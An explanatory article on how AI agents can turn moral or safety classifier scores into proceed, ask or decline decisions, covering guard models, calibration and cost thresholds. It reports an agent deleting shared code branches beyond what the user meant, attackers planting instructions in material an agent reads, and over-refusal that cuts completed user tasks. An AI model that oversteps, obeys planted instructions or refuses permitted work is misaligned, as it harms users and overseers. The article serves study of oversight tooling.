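# How an AI agent should act when its moral classifier is uncertain

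## What a moral classifier tells an agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages, running commands and moving money. A moral classifier is a model that scores how likely an action is to break a norm or cause harm. Developers attach one to an agent to check risky actions before they take effect. But the classifier returns only a number, often a middling one, and someone still has to decide what the agent should do when an action scores 0.4. A decision rule specifies this by mapping the score, and any other information the agent has, to a response.

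Suppose the manager of a charity tells an AI office assistant to "clear out the old donor records" and leaves for the day. The assistant finds a few thousand people in the database who have given nothing for years and prepares a command that would permanently delete their entries. Its moral classifier returns 0.4 for the deletion. The charity may have promised to erase lapsed donors' details, but an auditor might want the gift history next spring, or the manager might have meant only the duplicates.

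### From proposed action to score

An agent works in a loop. It proposes an action, the software around it executes the action, and the result comes back as material for the next step. The check belongs between the proposal and the execution, which is where Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, put theirs. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write such a check as a function of four inputs:

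y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here a is the proposed action, H the history of earlier actions and their results, u the user's request, and T the descriptions of the available tools. The output y is a safety label. In the charity example, a is the delete command, H contains the search results, and u is the manager's one-line request. Unless the assistant opened the charity's retention policy earlier, the policy is in none of the four inputs and cannot affect the label.

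The number comes from the way language models produce words. Before writing "safe" or "unsafe", the model computes a raw value z for every word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion, which keeps only the raw values of the label words and rescales them to sum to one:

score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

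If the raw value for "unsafe" is about 0.405 below the one for "safe", the score is 0.4. This does not guarantee that 40% of the actions with that score are harmful. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs, which has to be checked separately. Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. Mou and colleagues grade tool calls as safe (0.0), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (1.0), where 0.5 is a degree of severity rather than an even chance of harm.

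### What the labels mean

A score is a score *for* something, and classifiers differ a good deal in what that something is.

The oldest family of moral classifiers learns from people's moral judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has over 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the label records whether they clearly should not have done it. Crowdworkers relabelled the short scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also assumed that the text contains every relevant fact, so "I broke into a building"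 counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. A model trained this way has learned from easy cases, and the filtering was meant to remove cases like the donor records.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents the journal version of Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi labels a situation positive, negative or discretionary, which means that the choice is up to the individual. On unseen examples, its labels match the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. The crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and American, and Jiang and colleagues state that Delphi predicts such people's judgements, not moral truth. It rates eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there would find it offensive. If an agent asked Delphi about deleting old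 donor records, its answer would be a guess at what American crowdworkers think of that phrase.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) moved from judging stories to steering agents, using a classifier trained on ETHICS as an "artificial conscience" for programs that play text adventure games. To measure the programs' conduct, it annotated the games with a weaker kind of label, which counts an action as immoral if it is bad *pro tanto*, meaning bad in some respect that other considerations could outweigh. Destroying information is nearly always bad in some respect, but that doesn't mean the assistant should leave the records alone.

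Guard models, the second family, came out of content moderation, and their labels apply to text. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), "unsafe" means content that is generally harmful across most scenarios, with categories such as violence, self-harm and the disclosure of personal data. Other guards tie the label to whatever rules the operator supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default list of more than 80 risk types, but it lets operators change the rules and requires each verdict to rest on the rules in force at the time. *PAM* (2025) describes models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, that take the full text of a policy as part of their input. For these guards, "unsafe" means "against this policy", so a charity whose policy has no rule about donor data will get no warning about it.

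Text guards have a more basic weakness for agents, which *AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates with a command that erases a whole disk. The verdict of Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, depends on the words around the command and doesn't account for the erasure being irreversible.

Tool-call checkers are meant to fix this by judging the action in its context. Some work from explicit rules. *guardscope* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ShieldAgent, which extracts checkable rules from policy documents and tests sequences of actions against them. Others are trained models. The one from Zheng and colleagues reports separately whether the context contains a source of risk and whether the action is unsafe, because an agent can meet a malicious instruction and handle it correctly.

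Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a narrower label, used by the checker inside the AI company's coding agent. The checker mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One incident behind the design resembles the charity's. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. Anthropic says the checker should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. This label doesn't require anyone to think the deletion immoral. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the checker is now the default in Claude Code,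 so the authorisation label already applies to a lot of everyday work.

### Counting the mistakes

A designer turns a score into a choice by picking a threshold, the score at which the agent switches from one response to another. Wherever the threshold is set, the classifier still makes two kinds of mistake. A miss is a harmful action it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action it flags. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Mou and colleagues published for their checker, TS-Guard, on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo. In that benchmark, an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads.

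| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 315 | 37 (misses) | 352 |
| Harmless calls | 64 (false alarms) | 804 | 868 |
| Total | 379 | 841 | 1,220 |

For these figures, calls given the middle grade, "controversial", were flagged. When Mou and colleagues changed only the threshold to let that grade pass, the same model's false alarms on the same calls fell from 64 to 7, and its misses rose from 37 to 166.

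The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. In this benchmark, which is full of attacks, it is 352 out of 1,220, or 29%. Zheng and colleagues point out that unsafe actions are rare in ordinary use. Suppose only 1 call in 100 is harmful and TS-Guard errs at the same rates as before. Out of 10,000 calls, it would catch 89 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 730 false alarms. Only about 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 83% in the benchmark, so a flag from the same classifier would be much weaker evidence of harm.

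### Three reasons for a score of 0.4

A classifier may be uncertain because it lacks facts. The manager's sentence fits several situations, and deleting the records is harmless in some and harmful in others. Delphi's verdicts show how a single fact can change a judgement: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong again. Sometimes designers withhold facts on purpose. Anthropic strips the results of tool calls from its checker's input so that text planted there by an attacker cannot reach it. As a result, when an agent cancels a job the user never named, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. An agent should respond to this kind of uncertainty by gathering information. If the assistant reads the retention policy, looks for a backup, or asks what "old" was supposed to cover,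 a good classifier's score should move towards 0 or 1.

People may also disagree about the norm, even when the facts are settled. Suppose no law requires the charity to keep the records, no promise requires it to erase them, and the manager did mean all of them. Some of the staff think erasure respects the donors' privacy, while others think it wrongs families whose giving goes back decades. If the classifier's score reflects this disagreement, searching the files again won't change the score. Someone with the authority has to decide, or the charity needs a rule for weighing the views.

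A classifier's uncertainty may not reliably show whether people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 contentious stories that had divided forum users. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen contentious story than about a clear one, where guessing would give 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. These were 2020 models and much stronger ones exist now, but the result is a reason not to treat a middling score as a measure of controversy without running the same test.

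The input may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the score may mean very little. Mou and colleagues ran the text guard Qwen3Guard on the same 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, and it flagged only 6 of the 352 harmful ones. Its overall accuracy was 70.6%, slightly below the 71.1% that a checker would get by letting everything through. The same guard caught 85% of tool calls that followed from openly malicious requests, so the tool-call format alone doesn't explain the misses. The harmful calls in AgentDojo look like ordinary actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person because an attacker asked for it, and a model trained on harmful text has little to recognise in them.

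If the charity's database uses a command format that wasn't in the training data for the assistant's classifier, the score of 0.4 could as easily have been 0.05. Learning more about the donors would not make the score more reliable. The assistant should set the score aside, get a second check of a different kind, and take only reversible actions in the meantime.

A score alone cannot distinguish these cases, and current labels don't always help. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses "controversial" both for content whose harmfulness depends on context and for content whose classification varies by application. The labeling method blurs this distinction further. The team trained pairs of models, one inclined to flag content and the other to pass it, and marked as controversial whatever the two classified differently. An agent can use this label to identify a case near a boundary, but not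 to decide whether to look for a document or for a person.

### What the agent can do

The assistant has five responses open to it:

- Proceed, and delete the records.
- Penalise the deletion: subtract from its value an amount that grows with the score, then compare it with the alternatives. The penalty weight sets how much a bad score subtracts.
- Take a fallback action, a milder or reversible one, such as moving the records to a locked archive from which the manager can restore them.
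- Abstain: leave the records where they are and report the task as not done.
- Ask the manager, which hands over the decision. The general term is deferral.

They combine easily. The assistant could archive the records tonight and ask in the morning.

Abstaining at every doubt fails as a general policy because inaction can also do harm, though it may well be the right choice for a single irreversible deletion. If the charity did promise to erase lapsed donors' details, keeping them breaks the promise, and a later leak would expose people whose details should have been erased. In one scene from the games used by Hendrycks and colleagues, failing to help a victim counts as a wrong, as do stealing from the victim and destroying evidence. A classifier that scores only proposed actions will not detect a failure to help when the agent proposes nothing.

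Refusal also reduces the ordinary work an agent completes. Mou and colleagues tested an agent running on the language model GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With no guard, it completed 26.87% of its users' tasks and 56.16% of the attackers'. When TS-Guard's flags ended the whole run, those shares fell to 20.79% and 0.95%. When the agent instead received the warning and could revise its plan, it completed 42.78% of the users' tasks and 1.16% of the attackers'. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended runs also had a separate filter on its inputs, and part of the gain from feedback came from the agent no longer spending steps on the attackers' tasks. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the agent completed about 43% of users' tasks both with feedback and with no guard, and about six points less when flags ended the run.

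## Turning the costs of mistakes into thresholds

A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Deleting donor records that the charity needed is usually much worse than keeping records that the manager was entitled to erase, but a threshold of 0.5 would weight the two mistakes equally. If the designer can put a number on the harm from each mistake, the threshold can be calculated from those numbers, as long as the score is a true probability.

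Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. C_FA is the cost of accepting a harmful action, and C_FR is the cost of rejecting a harmless one. (FA stands for "false accept", which is a miss, and not for "false alarm".) Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejecting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_FR ≤ p × C_FA

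and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

The right-hand side is the Bayes threshold. If both mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If accepting a harmful action costs ten times as much as rejecting a harmless one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.091, so the agent should reject an action that has a 90% chance of being harmless. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the designer can measure both in euros, hours or invented points.

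### Adding the option of asking

Suppose that a wrongful deletion costs the charity 100 points. Declining a permitted deletion costs 5, because someone has to do the clear-out later. Asking a reliable person costs 2 for the interruption, after which the assistant does the right thing. The expected costs are 100p for proceeding, 2 for asking and 5(1 − p) for declining:

| Probability that the deletion is wrongful | Proceed | Ask | Decline | Cheapest |
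|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 4.95 | Proceed |
| 8% | 8 | 2 | 4.6 | Ask |
| 40% | 40 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| 70% | 70 | 2 | 1.5 | Decline |

Proceeding and asking have the same expected loss when 100p = 2, or p = 2%. Asking and declining have the same expected loss when 5(1 − p) = 2, or p = 60%. So the assistant should proceed when p is below 2%, ask when it is from 2% to 60%, and decline when it is above 60%. With the classifier's score of 0.4, it should ask.

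Above the upper limit, the agent should refuse without asking, because the person would probably say no. At a 70% chance of harm, asking helps only in the 30% of cases where the deletion is permitted. It saves 5 points in those cases, or 1.5 points on average, which is less than the 2 points lost by asking.

This kind of rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may withhold a label. In that literature, "reject" means that the classifier gives no label and passes the case on, so it corresponds here to asking, not declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and passing the case on costs c, the classifier should decide only when the probability is below c or above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it decides below 0.2 and above 0.8. The charity's band is lopsided because its two mistakes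 have different costs. In general, the band runs from c/C_FA to 1 − c/C_FR.

Asking is also worthwhile only if its cost is below a limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, puts that limit at 0.5 when every error costs 1, since a random guess costs that much on average. For the charity, the limit is 4.76 points, the expected cost at the probability where proceeding and declining are equally bad. If the manager is on a long flight and reaching them would cost 5, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should decline anything above 4.8%. If the reviewer sometimes errs, the expected cost of those errors adds to the cost of asking. A reversible option, such as the locked archive, adds a column to the table.

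The assistant usually doesn't need a precise probability. Any value between 2% and 60% leads to the same response, so an error matters only if it moves the score across a boundary. Such errors are hard to avoid near the lower boundary, because telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes hundreds of labelled cases, and mistaking a 3% risk for a 1% risk lets the deletion through. Chow derived the rule on the assumption that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors, and who proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

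### Choosing the costs

The charity has to supply the figures of 100, 5 and 2. It won't know them exactly, but often it doesn't need to. At a probability of 8%, asking beats proceeding as long as a wrongful deletion costs more than 25 points. At 40%, the choice is between asking and declining, and asking is better if an interruption costs less than 3 points. The cost of a wrongful deletion doesn't affect that second comparison, so the charity would do better to think about how much it minds being interrupted.

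One set of costs won't suit every action, because deleting a duplicate entry and deleting a donor's whole gift history are very different mistakes. The theory allows costs to vary, but the values are hard to set. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, writes the cost of passing a case on as c(x), which can differ for every case x.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, did this for 15,000 questions in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Language models acting as judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the one where a mistake would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these picks into a scale, and the researchers converted the scale into a cost L for each question. In their scoring, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses C_R. A model should therefore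 answer when its probability of being right is at least

(L − C_R) / (1 + L)

With L = 10 and C_R = 2, the model's confidence threshold is 73%. If C_R were 0, the threshold would be 91%.

To check the judges, Lei and colleagues had 25 people make the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the human and machine rankings was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That seems good enough for sorting actions into minor, serious and grave. But it doesn't show that one mistake is exactly twenty times as bad as another, because the rankings could agree perfectly even if the ratios were wrong.

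### Why costs should leave the probability alone

The probability of harm depends on evidence, such as the manager's words, the retention policy and the contents of the database, while the costs depend on what would happen after a mistake. Suppose the assistant learns that the charity's backup has failed. Nobody could then undo a wrongful deletion, so its cost rises from 100 to 1,000 and the lower boundary drops from 2% to 0.2%. The chance that the charity forbids the deletion stays at, say, 8%, because a failed backup is not evidence about what the charity permits.

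Raising the classifier's score to 0.7 as a precaution would count the broken backup twice, and the assistant would decline without asking. If the score instead fell to 0.001, the assistant would go ahead with the deletion when the charity had the most to lose.

Some facts affect both how harmful a mistake would be and how likely the action is to be wrong. A letter announcing an audit makes a wrongful deletion more harmful, and it also makes it more likely that the charity has to keep the records. The classifier's input should include the letter but not the figure of 1,000.

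The scores should also not depend on the costs, because operators store scores, compare them between versions of a model, and calibrate them on labelled cases. If editing the costs changed the scores, a calibration done under the old costs would no longer hold. Severity grades like those of Mou and colleagues cannot be used as p, because they already count how bad the action would be.

### When the prompt states the costs

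The easiest way to build a decision rule is to give a language model the evidence and the costs in one prompt and ask for both a probability and a decision. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking this way changes the probability the model gives. The task is code review, in which a model decides whether to accept a proposed change to a program, called a patch.

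They collected 360 issues from Python projects and two patches for each issue, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed. Four language models served as reviewers. Each received the issue, the patch, the surrounding code and a verdict of "warning" or "clear" from a separate monitoring model. The prompt also included one of two policies. In one, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally costly, and the printed threshold was 0.5. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and the printed threshold was 0.091. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and each reviewer judged 400 patches under both policies.

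As a check, the researchers also lowered the stated base rate of failures from 50% to 10%. The reported probabilities fell by 9 to 24 percentage points, as they should have. Changing the costs should have had no effect, but it moved the reported probabilities by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, depending on the reviewer.

Some of that movement was ordinary variation, because language models can give different numbers for the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues measured this variation on 40 cases per reviewer. After they subtracted it, between 2.0 and 6.8 points remained, so the policy's own effect was much smaller than the headline figures. The remainder was clearly above zero for three reviewers, but for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it could have been chance. The direction of the effect was still worrying, because three of the four reviewers gave lower risk estimates on average when bad patches became more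 costly.

One reviewer, Mistral-medium-3.5, often repeated the threshold as its probability estimate. When the prompt included the 10:1 policy's threshold, the model reported exactly that number in 37 of 80 cases with a "clear" verdict. It never reported that number when matched prompts left it out. All 37 reports came with a rejection, which the policy required when the estimate equaled the threshold. The model may have copied the number, or it may have produced the rejection first and then a probability to fit it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

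The researchers then added up the losses under the 10:1 policy. Each issue has one good and one bad patch, so rejecting both gives a loss of 1 and accepting both gives a loss of 10.

| Reviewer | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied in code to estimates from the 10:1 prompt | Threshold applied in code to estimates from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
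| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four reviewers did worse than a program that rejects every patch. Applying the threshold in code to the same estimates hardly helped, because most of the reviewers were already following it. GPT-5.5 followed it in 97% of its decisions. Most of the excess loss disappeared only when the estimates came from the prompt that weighted the mistakes equally.

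This was a modest success, because the values in the third column are close to 1 only because the rule rejected nearly everything, accepting at most 2.25% of patches. The researchers also built a fully separated system, in which the reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any costs and code combined its score with the monitor's before applying the threshold. At equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per issue, which is better than rejecting everything. At 10:1, it accepted none. Separation had removed an avoidable loss, but the scores weren't precise enough to identify a patch with less than a 9% chance of failing. That was hard when half the patches were bad by design, and it should be easier where most proposed actions are harmless.

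The labels in this study record whether a patch passed its tests, but people may never agree on whether the charity should keep its records. A moral classifier's scores may therefore not shift by the same amount. Still, a designer who puts the costs next to the request for a probability is using the same kind of prompt as the study, and can run the same comparison before relying on that prompt.

### When the penalty changes nothing

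*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that found almost the opposite failure. In its test, RiskEval, a model may answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. The model should answer when its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). For a penalty of 10, that is 0.909, which is the 10:1 threshold again, expressed as the chance of being right instead of the chance of a mistake. For a penalty of 100, it is 0.99.

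Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard, GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models made the choice that their stated confidence implied 12% to 62% of the time.

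The researchers then used code to decide whether to answer, applying the threshold to the confidence each model had stated. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. On the hardest questions, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from −0.775 to −0.462. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, the score for never answering. The models were overconfident, and no threshold can work well when stated confidence is so inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of about 85% on questions that it mostly got wrong.

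A few models did end slightly above zero on GPQA Diamond. GSM8K left little room for improvement, and GPT-5-nano lost a little there. It was underconfident, stating about 81% confidence in answers that were nearly always right, so the rule discarded correct answers.

In RiskEval, average stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is how an estimate should behave. This seems to contradict the shifts that Kudum and colleagues found, but part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, because an average can stay flat while individual estimates move up and down. Grok-4.3's estimates moved by 13.6 points in one direction or the other, yet its average changed by only 0.1 points in a smaller controlled set.

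The prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues told the models the penalty but not the threshold, while the code reviewers saw both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that showing a threshold matters. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities it assigned to the options, then told it to abstain below a stated threshold and measured again. The second set of confidence values already reflected the threshold. The parallel is only partial, because these were internal probabilities, not numbers the model wrote down.

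GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, whereas the RiskEval models had mostly failed to abstain more as the penalty rose. But it followed the instruction badly. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Giving a model an explicit threshold may therefore change its behavior more than stating a penalty does, but may also distort its confidence estimate. No experiment so far has tested this by varying the cost and the threshold separately with everything else fixed.

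### Later tests

Several groups have since tried similar set-ups, and their results depend heavily on the model and the wording.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got models to abstain more often by offering them 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also included a request for a confidence figure and some principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without the prompt and 56% with it. When the researchers varied the parts of the prompt, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Abstaining earned nothing in RiskEval, which may be one reason the models tested there kept answering.

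Even when abstaining is rewarded, a model that abstains often may not be weighing how bad a mistake would be. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports tests of 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, under a rule that rewarded abstaining more as the threshold rose. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points. The models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes, so an operator who saw only the 91% could easily have mistaken it for caution.

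Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037.

Stronger models can do this comparison. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a table of past cases and a penalty for each kind of mistake. It split their loss into a part due to wrong probabilities and a part due to choosing badly given those probabilities. On the simplest tasks, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort chose perfectly at all nine thresholds. With reasoning switched off, it picked the action with the lower expected loss only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the probability.

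Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a similar difference between stronger and weaker models. They presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. Of three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models behaved differently depending on the description, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet.

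So the failure in RiskEval, which used models from 2025, is partly out of date, because a current model that reasons before it answers can apply a simple cost rule. But GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning applied its threshold almost perfectly and still had the largest loss of the code reviewers, because its probability estimates were poor. Sun and colleagues also found that as their tasks became harder, the better models' remaining loss came mainly from wrong probabilities. For strong models, then, the best reason to leave costs out of the prompt is to keep them from distorting the probability estimate. Preventing mistakes in applying the threshold is a less important reason.

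Asking a model to be careful is no substitute for setting a threshold based on the costs of mistakes. Lei and colleagues told four models to evaluate the risk of each question before answering. For three of the models, this worked less well than a plain hint about refusing.

### Putting the rule in code

The charity's classifier takes the manager's request, the search results and the retention policy, and returns a probability. A settings file holds the costs 100, 5 and 2, and a few lines of code work out the three expected costs and choose the lowest. If the backup fails, someone changes 100 to 1,000 and leaves the classifier as it is. If the assistant later deletes something it shouldn't have, the log will show whether the probability or the costs were wrong.

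One objection is that a model's decision may draw on information that its stated probability leaves out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis and found that stated probabilities often didn't capture everything that guided the models' choices, although the gap was small for the strongest models. Sun and colleagues found cases where a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose better than its stated probability implied. Code that uses only the stated probability loses this information. With a weak classifier, it might make sense to have the model give a verdict as well, and to treat a refusal as a reason to ask even when the score is low.

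A single model can also maintain this separation. Kudum and colleagues suggest that it could commit to a risk estimate before it sees any costs. Sun and colleagues tried this order with Qwen3-8B, which gave its probability first and received the costs in a second message. Its decisions were better than with separate conversations, and the costs couldn't affect the estimates it had already given.

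A threshold in code guarantees only that the agent responds consistently to the costs. Moon applied one to his small models after recalibrating their confidence on labelled questions. When the labelled questions came from the same collection as the test questions, the coded threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. When he calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the coded threshold did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75.

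## Checking that the confidence score can be trusted

The charity's limits of 2% and 60% are probabilities of harm, but a classifier's score may not be. To check, the charity can have someone label past actions as harmful or harmless, then compare the labels with the scores. (People may disagree about the labels, which is a separate problem.) If the classifier is calibrated, about 20% of the actions with a score of 0.2 are harmful, and about 90% of those with a score of 0.9 are.

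A classifier can pass this check in one setting and fail it in another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats calibration as a property of a model on a particular mix of cases, so a good result on a hospital's records wouldn't show that the classifier is well calibrated on a charity's.

### Measuring the error

Suppose the charity labels 100 past actions, and the classifier gave each of them one of three scores:

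| Score | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 5 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group counted by its size:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11

So the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average. Real scores take many values, so the tester has to sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Studies of guard models usually bin by confidence in the chosen label, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "safe".

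The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0. With a score of 0.9, a harmful action adds 0.01 to the total and a harmless one adds 0.81. The total in the table is 12, which gives a Brier score of 0.12. If the charity replaced each score with the true share of harmful actions in its group, the Brier score would fall to 0.1025. The difference, 0.0175, comes from miscalibration. The remaining 0.1025 is there because every group mixes harmful and harmless actions.

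Under the charity's costs, these errors wouldn't change what the assistant does. It would ask at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and decline at 70% and 90%. An error of one or two points near the 2% limit would matter more than any of the gaps in the table.

A useless classifier can also have an excellent ECE. A model that gave all 100 actions a score of 0.21, the overall share of harm, would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.166. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score because a model gets its best expected result by reporting its actual confidence.

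ECE can also stay low when a classifier misses rare harms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the classifier gives all ten a score near zero. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves a bound under which those misses add at most 0.001 to the ECE. In one of the paper's tests, Prompt-Guard-2, which detects planted instructions, had an ECE of 0.062. Because only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, a detector that scored every input zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt-Guard-2's scores were on average 0.907 away from the right answer.

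Biswas calls that second figure a calibration error too, which seems too strong, because even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.01 is far from 1 on the one action in 100 that is harmful. The figure still shows how confidently the detector misses attacks, and an operator needs to know that as well as the ECE.

### Repairing the scores

Developers usually repair scores after training, with a small function that turns each raw score into a better probability. The simplest is temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, T:

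1. Turn the score into odds. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9.
2. Raise the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, this is the square root, 3.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

To find T, the developer tries different values on labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training, and keeps the value that gives the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake raises it a lot. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if the classifier's high scores are too high and its low scores are too low.

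It wouldn't help the charity, because the classifier in the table overstates the risk at every score. With T = 2, a score of 0.1 would rise to 0.25, further from the true 5%. Platt scaling handles this case by adding a second number, b, that shifts all the scores up or down:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the labelled cases by score and calculates the share that were harmful at each score. Wherever that share drops from one score to the next, the procedure merges the two groups and uses their average, repeating until no drops remain. Suppose there are 50 actions at each of the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the harmful shares are 4%, 20%, 10% and 70%. The procedure merges the middle two groups, so the corrected scores are 4%, 15%, 15% and 70%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern,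 but it needs plenty of data. In a small sample, it may assign a group zero risk because none of the group's few cases were harmful.

These repairs don't make a classifier better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but not change the AUROC. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, as does Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes the AUROC.

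Some decision rules depend almost entirely on how the scores rank cases. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use a score to decide which cases a simple model can handle instead of a more accurate one. They set the threshold directly on labelled cases, so their guarantee holds however badly calibrated the scores are. Recalibrating the scores cut the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of cases sent to the simple model by at most 2.5 percentage points. The charity's cost rule, by contrast, uses the probability itself.

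Temperature scaling can change decisions unless the threshold is 0.5, the only score it never moves. Reports that it leaves decisions unchanged assume that threshold. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had to use a temperature of 9.0 when the language model Llama-3.1-8B acted as a content moderator. That temperature turns a score of 0.001 into 0.32. With the charity's costs, the assistant would then ask instead of proceeding. But about half of Hu's test cases were harmful, so the 0.32 is right only for a similar mix of cases.

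### Correcting for the base rate

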